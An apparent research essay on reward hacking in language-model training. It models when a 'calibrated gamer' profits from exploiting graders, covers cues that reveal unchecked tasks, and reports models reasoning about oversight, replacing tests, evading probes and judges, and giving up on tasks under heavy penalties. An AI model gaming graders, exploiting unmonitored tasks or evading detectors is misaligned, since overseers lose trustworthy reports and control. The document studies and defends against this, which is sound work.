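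This advantage could in principle be permanent, since it doesn't depend on the gamer making mistakes. But the gamer can learn when thinking about the grader is worthwhile, and so do less of it. It might consider the grader only when it sees a suspicious test, or rely on shortcuts it worked out during earlier training. A model could then behave like a careful reward-seeker without reasoning about reward each time.

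In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common during training while the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. This suggests that a model can reason more about oversight without using more tokens. The added reasoning may still have displaced useful work, but evidently not enough to stop the trend.

### Where a calibrated gamer stops

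Suppose that gaming always passes the ordinary grader and earns 1, while honest work passes with probability *h*. A separate detector flags gaming at rate *d* and honest work at rate *f*, and every flagged attempt loses *L*. The expected rewards are:

gaming: 1 − *d·L*

honest work: *h* − *f·L*

Gaming pays when the first is larger, which is the same as:

*d* − *f* < (1 − *h*)/*L*

The left-hand side is the detector's Youden's index. The right-hand side is the gamer's potential gain from cheating, 1 − *h*, divided by the penalty, *L*. The detector has to be better on hard tasks because honest work fails more often there.

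| Chance that honest work passes | Index needed to deter gaming, *L* = 1 | Index needed to deter gaming, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If a detector flags 60% of gaming attempts and 10% of honest ones, its index is 0.5. With a penalty of 1, a calibrated gamer then works honestly on tasks it can solve more than half the time and games only the harder ones. It therefore misses the practice on those harder tasks that might have made honest work earn more reward than gaming.

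This retreat upsets the balance between the two kinds of episode. Suppose tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels from impossible to certain. A model that games every task gains 0.5 on average from passing more often and loses 0.5 through the detector, so the two cancel. A calibrated gamer games only the harder half and comes out 0.125 ahead of an aligned model. A developer who tested a model that games every task would therefore find no net pressure, even though a calibrated gamer would still have an advantage.

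Raising the penalty to 3 makes gaming worse than honest work on every task if the detector's index is above one third, and the same detector's index is 0.5. But the penalty also applies to honest attempts that the detector wrongly flags, so giving up can earn more than honest work. On a task that honest work solves 10% of the time, the expected reward for honest work is 0.1 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.2. Gaming earns −0.8, and giving up earns 0 if the detector never flags a blank answer.

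A calibrated gamer would therefore give up on any task it could solve less than 30% of the time. An aligned model that kept trying would earn less, so training would again favour the gamer. The higher penalty has stopped the original exploit but created a new mismatch between the reward and what the developers wanted. Reducing false alarms or giving partial credit for serious attempts would help.

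### What happens if the gamer can see the checks

A detector that runs on only some tasks is weaker if the gamer can tell which ones. Suppose a detector with an index of 0.8 runs on a random half of tasks, and the penalty is 1. If the gamer can't tell which half, it faces an average index of 0.4 on every task, so it games the tasks where honest work succeeds less than 60% of the time.

If a file name or an unusual phrase in the prompt marks the checked tasks, the gamer can treat the two halves separately. It games every unchecked task, but games a checked task only if honest work would succeed less than 20% of the time. If difficulties are spread evenly, it games 60% of tasks with or without such a marker, but the marker raises its average advantage over an aligned model from 0.18 to 0.26.

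The cue also misleads the developers. They would see gaming on 20% of the tasks they check and might assume a similar rate on the rest, but the gamer is exploiting every unchecked task.

One of OpenAI's transcripts shows a model making this kind of judgement after being told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered that there might be no penalty because "they can't know", then reasoned that someone could inspect its tool calls and decided that it had better obey. An aligned model would not have needed to consider whether anyone could check.

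### Evidence that models reason about graders

The calibrated gamer is an idealisation, but recent models do some of what the argument requires. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. In the 2026 follow-up, OpenAI traced the habit to capabilities training, before any safety training. During that training, which contained no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

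The follow-up also looked for *metagaming*, a broader category covering any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. Metagaming became more common in both alignment tests and tests of ability. The model speculated about hidden tests and how a scoring program might work, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

Successful reward hacking was still very rare across the training environments. The model may have thought about the grader and concluded that honest work usually scored best, as a calibrated gamer would. Or its reasoning may have had little influence on its behavior. The transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

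Højmark and colleagues provide better evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. In another experiment, their invented documents described a grader that rewarded either honesty or completing the task at any cost, and an OpenAI leadership that wanted the opposite. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The supposed grader's preference had a much larger effect on whether the model kept its promise late in training than early on. The same pattern appeared in a test where a model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

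Evidence from Anthropic also supports this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. However, a model can know how a grader works and still do what the developers want, so awareness alone does not show that it is seeking reward.

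Safety training doesn't reliably remove a model's reasoning about its grader. On an impossible coding task, the share of o3's attempts that contained this reasoning, called metagaming, fell only from 62.1% at the end of capabilities training to 58.3% at release. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour almost disappeared. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had adopted better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that metagaming increased again when models received more capabilities training after safety training, but doesn't examine this in depth.

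### Is it still worth confining the gamer?

A model that games only a few tasks does honest work on the others, which may be most of what its developers need. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* recommends better reward signals for this reason. Better signals make the model pursue something closer to what the developers want, even if they don't improve its motives.

Confining gaming could also help change the motive, because small losses matter when the gamer and the aligned model otherwise tie. In the earlier example, the gamer lost 0.02 per task by thinking about the grader and gained 0.2 from each exploit. If better checks reduce exploitable tasks from 20% to 5%, the gamer goes from 0.02 ahead to 0.01 behind. The checks would only have to make opportunities too rare to be worth looking for, even if gaming never lost by much on any one task. This works only if the gamer can't easily recognise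 the remaining opportunities.

But the remaining tasks could be among the most important. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises particular concern about AI systems that do research on safety and strategy, where good work is difficult and poor work is hard to detect. Both conditions make gaming more attractive in the formula above. A gamer could do reliable work on everything developers can check easily, and produce convincing but bad research where developers most need help.

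What happens after training is also uncertain. *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that always act as if they might be in training from models whose other motives take over when they think nobody is grading them. Training should favour the first kind, because a model loses reward if it stops trying to please the grader while it is still being graded. But this pressure may be weak if even the most realistic training tasks are less convincing than real use. The effect of other motives taking over would depend on what they are. A model with some good motives might do better safety research once it stopped trying to please a grader, while one with even a slight desire for long-term power might start to act on it.

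## What would developers need to know to build episodes that favour the aligned motive?

The main objection to building such episodes is that developers who know which tasks reward gaming can correct the grader on those tasks instead. In the earlier break-even example, developers would need small gaps favouring the aligned motive on 40% of tasks to offset an exploit on 5%, and the model would still practise the exploit. Correcting the grader on the 5% removes the pressure to game and lets the model learn those tasks properly.

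Some repairs are simple. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 paper on changing models' internal representations to stop them from tampering with their own tests, concedes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several such repairs. Beam's developers graded each code submission in a separate environment, so that the model's changes to its own environment could not affect the grading. They also deleted later project history that could reveal the solution. A language-model judge checked passing submissions for signs of hacking, and a successful hack scored zero.

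A repair also creates aligned-favouring episodes until the model learns about it.

The objection is weaker where developers can't tell what a correct verdict would be. They can check a sorting function thoroughly, but not a research plan. Redwood Research considers it infeasible to make every training signal match what developers want. It suggests making oversight as good as possible in a particularly influential part of training, and relying more on generalisation where good behaviour is hard to verify. Developers could use episodes that favour the aligned motive in checkable domains this way, but only if the effect transfers to domains that are hard to check, and the evidence on transfer is mixed.

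Developers can also use *inoculation prompting*, which permits the exploit during training so that an aligned model can collect the same reward as a gamer. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models hacked almost every time with such a prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes instilling a *spillway motivation*, a relatively harmless desire to score well, before reinforcement learning. One way to instil it is to train on synthetic documents, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that this did not prevent the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

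### How wrong answers spread among accepted ones

To build an episode that favours honest work, developers need to know something about correctness that the ordinary grader misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin, examines why training alone doesn't supply this information. The paper uses *hack* to mean any wrong answer that the grader accepts, even an honest mistake. It assumes that the grader accepts all correct answers, so each answer is correct, a hack or rejected.

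Let *p* be the probability that the grader accepts an answer, and *q* the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks. For each of the three groups, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Call these directions *C* for correct answers, *H* for hacks and *N* for rejected answers. With *z* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), plain policy gradient gives:

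d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(*H* − *C*)·(*C* − *N*) + *q* × |*H* − *C*|²]

The hacked share grows when the sum in square brackets is positive. The second term of that sum is the *hack bias*. Hacks make up a share *q* of the accepted answers, so they contribute that share of the reinforcement. The hack bias is never negative, and for given directions it grows with the hacked share, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

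The first term is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. The dot denotes an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, a model might pass more tests by attending more closely to the examples in the prompt. If this helps lookup tables more than general programs, leakage is positive. If the model instead learns better algorithms, general programs probably gain more than lookup tables. Leakage is then negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

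Moya and colleagues consider a case with one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each answer. The leakage is then −1 and |*H* − *C*|² is 2, so the bracketed term is 2*q* − 1. The hacked share grows when hacks outnumber correct answers and shrinks when they are outnumbered, even though both earn the same reward. In a real model, different answers share parameters, so the tipping point could be anywhere or might not exist.

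When hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers, the number of correct answers doesn't always fall. If acceptance rises from 50% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 40%, correct answers increase from 40% to 54% of all answers. In simulations that began with two-thirds of answers accepted, the proportion of correct answers rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell when the share was 30%, and fell from the start when the share was 50%. The training reward rose in all three cases.

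### Why training records can't reveal the wrong answers

Suppose the grader accepts two different programs for the same task. Both could be correct, or one could be wrong on inputs that the tests don't cover. The grader gives the same verdicts in either case, so the model produces the same attempts, receives the same rewards and goes through the same updates. A monitor with access only to the training record must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

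Developers can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. For any accepted answer, Moya and colleagues can describe a world consistent with the record in which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time. They prove that no method using the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers. If two worlds swap the labels of the hacks and the correct answers, an update that removes hacks in one world removes correct answers in the other. More detailed logs don't help, and neither does a penalty on how far the model changes.

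These results rule out guarantees, but a monitor can still work well in practice if it uses outside knowledge. A programmer who sees a calendar table with only three entries knows that it fails for other months, regardless of the test results.

### What audits add

Audits can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use audited answers to estimate which parameter changes would make hacks more common, then steer training in the opposite direction. If they audit a random quarter of accepted answers, they count each hack they find as four, so the estimate is right on average.

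This correction can also suppress correct answers, because correct answers and hacks share parameters. The paper's main method, *projected audit correction*, therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so at the moment it is applied, the remaining correction raises the probability of correct answers by as much as it lowers the probability of hacks. The hacked share falls whenever the correction is stronger than the bias and leakage combined.

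The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The grader checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also included a hint that ended with the right two digits but was wrong earlier, so a model that copied the hint would pass without solving the task.

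The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were copied from the hint and 40% had a wrong final digit. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 answers in total. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
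| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Under GRPO alone, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. With the projected correction, an average of 72 audits per run worked nearly as well as 293. The projection mattered less than the audits. It raised correctness faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the simple correction. But the simple correction finished at least as high.

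The result depends on favourable conditions. The grader never rejected a correct answer in the required format. Many mathematics checkers do, and with such a grader, a fall in hacks might not mean a rise in correct answers. The theory also assumes that audits cover every hack the model produces during training. The experiment audited only a sample, but any accepted answer could be in it, and a short calculation labelled each audited answer perfectly. Real audits would be less reliable, and some work might be impossible to audit.

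The experiment also does not settle whether developers should build episodes in one domain to influence another. The audits corrected the reward on the same task that rewarded hacking, which is what the objection recommends. Auditing one kind of task and measuring hacking on a different, unaudited kind would have been more informative.

### Which answers to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares ways of allocating a limited number of audits in GRPO. The best method reported first audits groups in which few attempts passed the ordinary grader. On LeetCode programming problems, this brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same audit budget rule and penalty, used about twice as many audits, and between 36% and 52% of attempts were still hacks late in training.

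The reward for a caught hack also matters. Suppose two of eight attempts are hacks that pass, the other six are honest failures, and passing earns 1 while failing earns 0. Without an audit, GRPO reinforces the two hacks. If an audit cuts their reward to 0, all eight attempts have the same reward and the group has no effect on training. If it cuts their reward to −1, GRPO discourages the hacks relative to the honest failures. A rule like Beam's, which gives successful hacks zero, would therefore produce no pressure against hacking in a GRPO group with no honest successes.

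### Hidden tests and secure tasks

Hidden tests favour an aligned motive when honest work tends to pass them and gaming doesn't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, then uses hidden tests to check whether the features work together. For a calendar program, the visible tests might check adding days to a date and finding the day of the week. A hidden test might check whether the program can find the day of the week 100 days after a given date.

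The researchers measure reward hacking by the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. All the leading agents they tested passed almost all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Some of the gap may reflect ability, because an honest but weak programmer could also get each feature right and fail to combine them.

To use this design in training, developers need to know what the specification implies beyond the visible tests. Otherwise, the hidden tests may favour gaming. For example, if a hidden test requires a particular error message that the specification never mentions, an honest program passes only by chance, while a gamer might guess the message from similar tests. Beam's developers used language-model judges to look for hidden tests that required unsupported assumptions.

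Models may also anticipate hidden tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that coding agents reasoned about hidden tests and graders. Like the calibrated gamer, an agent that expects good hidden tests may do honest work without changing its motive.

Another design uses tasks that developers believe no exploit can pass. An attempted hack earns nothing, while honest work can still succeed. Roger Dearnaley's proposal *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* suggests choosing environments that models trained to hack have failed to exploit, even after developers made the tasks harder. Their failure is good evidence that an environment is secure against those models, but a more capable model might find an exploit they missed.

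### Tasks with a planted flaw

Developers can also plant a flaw and watch for models that use it. Dearnaley suggests a simple change that could occasionally make any of a large set of secure tasks hackable. When a model succeeds on one of the altered tasks, a judge or an automated monitor checks whether it used the flaw, and it receives a severe penalty in training if it did. Developers need to know only what using their own flaw looks like, not every way to hack the task.

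EleutherAI's collection of hackable coding problems gives examples of planted flaws. In the easiest problem, a program passes if it contains a certain comment. In a harder one, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the program, so the program can change the inputs to ones with known answers. The researchers pair each exploitable grader with a secure one and treat a higher score from the exploitable grader as a sign of hacking.

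Planted flaws would be most useful if training against them also reduced the use of flaws that developers don't know about. EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments suggest that the tendency to exploit flaws can generalise in some models. They trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When not asked to look for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B. Learning not to use exploits may generalise differently, which experiments that penalise gaming could test.

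### Rewarding models for reporting flaws

Dearnaley's main idea is to reward a model for reporting a flawed task. The model could use a tool to explain the flaw, and an accepted report would earn perhaps 110% of the normal reward for passing. As evidence, the model would submit two nearly identical wrong answers, only one of which exploits the flaw. If only that answer passes, the flaw is probably real. Several language-model judges would examine the report, and a human security expert would confirm it before developers fixed or withdrew the task.

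With these rewards, a model that reports a flaw earns 0.1 more than one that exploits it. But a calibrated gamer would also report the flaw to earn the bonus, so the bonus might do little to separate the two motives. Its main benefit would be that developers could use confirmed reports to find accepted answers that may be wrong, which they can't do with an ordinary training record.

A gamer that cares about future tasks might still not report a flaw. If exploiting the flaw always earns a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 later tasks where honest work succeeds 30% of the time, reporting it gains 0.1 now but loses about 700 later. A gamer that cares only about the current episode would report the flaw to get the bonus.

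The judges also have to be accurate. If a rejected report earned nothing, reporting a real flaw would earn more reward than using it only if the judges accepted more than 91% of valid reports. On a task that honest work solves 10% of the time, a false report would earn more on average than honest work if the judges accepted more than 9% of false reports. Dearnaley proposes penalising models that often make false reports, especially about tasks that developers believe are secure. After an occasional mistake, the model would try the task again without the option to report it, and judges would check whether it used the hack it had described.

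Dearnaley says the proposal is untested and might make models better at hacking. One commenter asked how developers could punish a hack they discovered late, since the model would have changed by then. Dearnaley suggested returning to an earlier checkpoint, correcting the score and resuming training from there.

*rlvr that rewards red teaming the training environment*, a similar proposal from August 2026, lets the model see its score before deciding whether to submit its answer or a bug report. Commenters pointed out that one report could stop a large training run while a human reviewed it. If a language model reviewed the reports instead, training would reward reports that fooled the reviewer. Another commenter noted that a promise of higher reward works only on a model already motivated by reward.

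One commenter suggests giving the reported instructions to a weaker model and checking whether its reward rises sharply on a random set of tasks. The commenter would reinforce only the report and never penalise the preceding attempt, because a penalty could teach the model to hide exploits. Dearnaley, by contrast, wants severe penalties for hacking planted flaws. Developers may be able to combine the two approaches by penalising only hacks that the model fails to report.

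Reports are easiest to verify when the exploit breaks a clear rule, such as reading a file that should be inaccessible. Reports that a test has an unintended trivial solution, or that a judge rewards shallow research, are harder to verify. Reporting may therefore work best in domains where developers could already repair the grader.

### What the designs cost

Audits require the most ongoing labour. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 groups of 16 attempts produces about a million attempts. If half pass and developers audit a quarter of the passing attempts, they need 128,000 audits, or about 21,000 hours of work at ten minutes each. Auditing the most suspicious groups first would reduce this workload. Hidden tests and planted flaws take effort to create, but software can then apply them many times.

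Audits and judges can also punish honest work by mistake. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 accepted answers come from gaming, and a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of honest answers. The judge flags 18 gamed answers and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the penalties fall on honest work. The average penalty is still much larger for gaming, so the pressure favours the aligned motive. But training would also discourage whatever triggered the false alarms, which could include unusual but correct solutions. EleutherAI had a related problem in one of its training runs, where many apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that the weaker grader had missed.

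Planted flaws are less likely to cause this kind of error, because developers know exactly which exploit to look for. But they can look artificial, and a model that learns to recognise them can avoid them and keep exploiting real flaws. EleutherAI tries to disguise the clues to its planted flaws as specifications, logs or error messages. Developers could also reuse flaws that models had found in real training tasks, leaving a few in place and monitoring them. These would look natural because nobody designed them as traps, though a model that had already earned reward from them might be harder to discourage from exploiting them.

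## What happened when training penalised gaming?

Researchers have tested penalties by building a training environment with a known loophole, letting a model learn to exploit it, and then repeating the training with a detector that lowers the reward for exploits. Gaming almost vanished in some of these experiments, but in others it survived in a form the detector missed, or the penalty stopped the model from attempting the task.

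### Replacing the tests

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its program, but not that the program could replace this function by defining its own run_tests(). They counted a response as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

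Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Without a penalty, hacking became the model's main behaviour within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO in every run, and the trained model hacked in 79% of responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

A program that passed earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for correct formatting, and a program that failed usually earned just the 0.5. When a monitor flagged a response as a hack, the researchers either subtracted 3 points or left the response out of the update (*screening*). They ran each condition three times for 200 steps.

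With an exact monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. In both cases the model also became better at programming than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. The remaining hacking under screening probably came from responses that both solved the problem and replaced the tests. These kept their full reward, so the tendency to replace tests continued to grow. The penalty discouraged that tendency too, because GRPO's credit applies to the whole response.

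The researchers then flipped some of the exact monitor's verdicts at random. If they flipped both kinds of verdict equally often, a 90%-accurate monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of other responses, which gives it a Youden's index of 0.8, while a 70%-accurate monitor has an index of 0.4. The penalty equalled the reward for passing, so under the earlier stopping-point formula, gaming earns more reward on average than honest work wherever honest work succeeds less often than 1 minus the index.

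| Monitor | Gaming should pay where honest success is below | Hacking after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
| 70% accurate | 60% | No run above 20% |
| 90% accurate | 20% | 15% on average; one run of three broke out |
| Exact | Nowhere | About 0% |

The entry for the 70% monitor is inferred from the number of failures. Only one penalty run across all the monitors ended above 20% hacking, and that was the breakout with the 90% monitor.

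### Why the noisier monitor did no worse

The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start. At that success rate, a hack and an honest attempt both average 0.8 points with the 90% monitor. With the 70% monitor, a hack averages 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.2. The formula therefore predicts strong pressure towards hacking with the 70% monitor, but no hacking broke out in those runs.

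Training may have stopped too early. The formula gives the direction of the pressure, but not how long hacking takes to grow from its starting rate of 0.09%. The 70% monitor halves the reward gap. GRPO divides that gap by the spread of rewards, which the monitor's false alarms widen. At a 20% success rate, the push towards hacking is about a third as strong as with no monitor. If hacking normally takes 80 to 100 steps to become common, it would take roughly 240 to 300 with this monitor, and these runs ended at 200.

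Three runs are also too few to rank the monitors. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40 to 60% hacking, so the averages depend on how many runs reached the higher range. If one run in three reaches it on average, none of three runs will do so about 30% of the time.

The breakout with the 90% monitor was partly bad luck. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, and for a while the average reward for hacking exceeded that of other responses. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of responses and averaged 0.8 points. An honest failure earned 0.5, or 0.2 once false alarms are counted. Hacking therefore still earned more than honest work on problems the model couldn't solve, even if honest work earned more on the rest.

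The researchers suggest that a penalty of 4 points would probably have prevented this. A hack would then average −0.1 points, less than an honest failure earns. By the same calculation, the 70% monitor would need a penalty above 7.5 points, and it would wrongly penalise three in ten honest responses.

### Accuracy, false alarms and coding skill

A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate during training, yet the three runs with the probe penalty ended with 0% hacking. The researchers wonder whether the probe picked up early signs of hacking. The accuracy figure is misleading, because each run contained at most three hacks among some 51,000 responses. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the probe wrongly flagged about one in five honest responses, and it is almost no guide to the share of hacks the probe would catch.

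Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95% of hacks. Penalising the responses it flagged kept hacking below 20% in all three runs. Screening, which discarded those responses instead, let hacking break out in two of three runs. It discarded so many responses that few were left in each update, so the few hacks the judge missed had a large influence.

False alarms limited how well models learned to code. Across the penalty runs, final performance was higher with more accurate monitors (a correlation of 0.75). At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with penalties solved 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than models trained with screening. Penalising a program wrongly flagged as gaming discourages everything in it, including good code, which is the practical objection to using a larger penalty to make up for a weak detector.

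### When the detector's errors have a pattern

Random errors are an easier test of a detector than real ones, because the model has no pattern to learn. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the coding experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten seeds per condition and up to 400 steps. They also used a probe trained on data from other domains and a larger language model as judge, which are closer to the monitors a developer would have. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole.

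Most runs with these realistic monitors still ended in hacking. Monitors with random errors did at least as well at the same or lower accuracy. With more seeds and longer runs, the more accurate random-error monitors also left less hacking, as expected. The earlier result for the 70% monitor was probably an accident of short runs and few seeds.

In Wong and colleagues' runs with realistic monitors, the models learned to produce hacks that both the probe and the judge were less likely to flag. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how accurate it would remain. Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors in graders seems to apply equally to detectors of gaming.

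A probe can be more robust if its training data come from the environment where it will be used. Wong and colleagues trained one on outputs from three unpenalised runs, and when they repeated those runs with the penalty, hacking did not emerge in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but in those runs the models' internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, by about as much as in the runs where ordinary probes had failed. Hacking might therefore have emerged in a longer run. The successful probe in *Steering RL Training* was also trained on examples of the same loophole, which may be why it worked so well.

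Stronger or more frequent intervention suppressed hacking better, but it also made the monitor's verdict a larger part of the reward, and the models learned to evade the monitor more often. Adding easier problems reduced hacking with and without a monitor, as the stopping-point formula would predict.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and to a biography task that rewarded invented facts. Some of their designs reduced hacking to its level before training.

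### Small penalties with exact detection

*Countdown-Code* eliminated detector errors. Its task is to combine given numbers into a target number, and a model can cheat by editing the test file or the problem itself. Comparing the files before and after the model's attempt reveals every edit.

The penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had learned from worked examples that included a few hacks. Without a penalty, it ended up hacking over 96% of the time. In the penalised runs, an honest solution received a reward of 1, a failure 0, and a hack 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

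All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, and larger penalties suppressed it faster. The model's success at honest solutions recovered and kept improving. Telling the model in the prompt not to touch the tests suppressed hacking even sooner, but the stricter wording reduced honest success to zero.

Under the formula with exact detection, gaming earns more on average than honest work where honest success is below 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the penalty. Honest success reached about 78% in a run whose worked examples contained no hacks, so an honest attempt could eventually earn more on average than even the most lightly penalised hack, which is worth 0.75. Hacking would still earn more on the hardest problems, and the hacking that remained could have been concentrated there. Separate hacking rates for easy and hard problems would show whether it was.

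The penalty also affected tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that were hacks was 38% after training without a penalty and 15% after training with the largest one. On LeetCode problems, the shares were 14% and 3%. But only 3% of the original model's passing HumanEval solutions were hacks, so the penalty seems to have limited the spread of a new tendency to hack without eliminating it. *Countdown-Code* does not report the number of repeated runs, which matters because the Qwen3-4B results varied so much between seeds.

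### Continuing the training

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed penalised models for up to 360 steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems where the model could read the tests but not change them. It could cheat by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. They told the model explicitly in the prompt that this counted as success.

A program's reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty weight times a detector's score between 0 and 1. The paper's detector, HackTrace, reads the model's internal activity as it writes the program. It was trained on examples of attempted shortcuts, including failed ones. The paper compares HackTrace with a *self-report probe*, which adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, fills in "Yes" as the answer, and reads the model's activity at that point.

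In one set of runs, the training problems came in two versions, one with correct tests and one with a test that required a wrong answer. A program could pass the second version only by cheating. Without a penalty, 82% of the passing solutions on new problems came from cheating. The table gives this share for the runs with penalties.

| Penalty weight | Detector | Steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
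| 0.5 | HackTrace | 81% | 95% |
| 0.5 | Self-report | 53% | 41% |
| 1 | HackTrace | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1 | Self-report | 39% | 38% |
| 10 | HackTrace | 3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | Self-report | 4% | 0.7% |

The earlier period had 16 seeds, and the later one had between five and eight. The results for the weaker penalties varied widely from seed to seed.

With a penalty weight of 1, the opposing episodes described earlier can nearly balance. With HackTrace, a cheating program that passed earned about 0.11 on average, an honest program that passed earned 0.99, and a failed attempt earned −0.05. On problems with a wrong test, cheating earned 0.16 more than honest work. On problems with correct tests, honest attempts passed about 29% of the time in the later period and averaged about 0.25, so cheating earned 0.14 less. If each kind of problem made up half of the training, the two gaps would almost cancel.

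Cheating nevertheless disappeared on new problems and was still at 0% over steps 260 to 360. All of these problems had correct tests, so the model may have stopped cheating only where an honest solution could pass. It could often tell when a test was wrong, because a failed attempt returned the test case it had failed. Cheating rates on new problems with wrong tests would show whether the model had stopped cheating on those too.

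The self-report probe gave cheating programs lower scores, so at the same weight a cheating pass still earned about 0.33, more than the average honest attempt earned on either version of the problems. Cheating therefore persisted, reaching 51% of passing solutions over steps 260 to 360.

At a weight of 0.5, the rewards favoured cheating on most problems under both detectors. They don't explain why the runs with HackTrace cheated more, since HackTrace penalised cheating more heavily. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

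### Models that stopped answering

A weight of 10 kept cheating low with both detectors, but with the self-report probe it also led to large penalties for honest programs in runs where every problem had correct tests. The probe gave these programs modest scores, which were then multiplied by 10. Late in the first 120 steps, an honest program that passed lost about 2 points on average, twice what it earned for passing.

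Many models stopped submitting programs. At step 120, none of the attempts on new problems were empty without a penalty, compared with 41% under the self-report penalty. By step 360, the share of empty attempts under the penalty had risen to 90%, while honest passes had fallen from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%. This would have looked like a success if only cheating had been counted. The earlier calculation predicted this outcome for a large penalty with too many false alarms.

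HackTrace deducted only about 0.05 points from an honest pass, and its models still passed honestly in 22% of attempts at step 360, although one of the ten runs had almost stopped answering. A self-report probe trained on more complete labels also avoided the collapse. The quality of the training examples therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of detector.

The self-report method did better in a smaller experiment, in which Qwen3.5-4B solved short Python tasks with one visible test and several hidden ones. Without a penalty, seven of ten runs ended in hacking, two solved nothing and one stayed honest by the researchers' criterion. With the penalty, seven were honest, two hacked and one solved nothing. The average share of tasks on which a program passed every test rose from about 1% to 29%.

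### Gaming that returned

Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector that uses only the words and short phrases in the finished files. Before the detector became part of the reward, it scored a cheating program above an honest one about 95% of the time on new problems (an AUC of about 0.95).

At a weight of 10, this text detector limited cheating to 5.6% of passing training attempts during the first 120 steps, but the share rose to 46% over the next 120. By then the detector's AUC had fallen to 0.14, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually scored honest programs as more suspicious than cheating ones. The models were still using shortcuts but had changed how they wrote their programs. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

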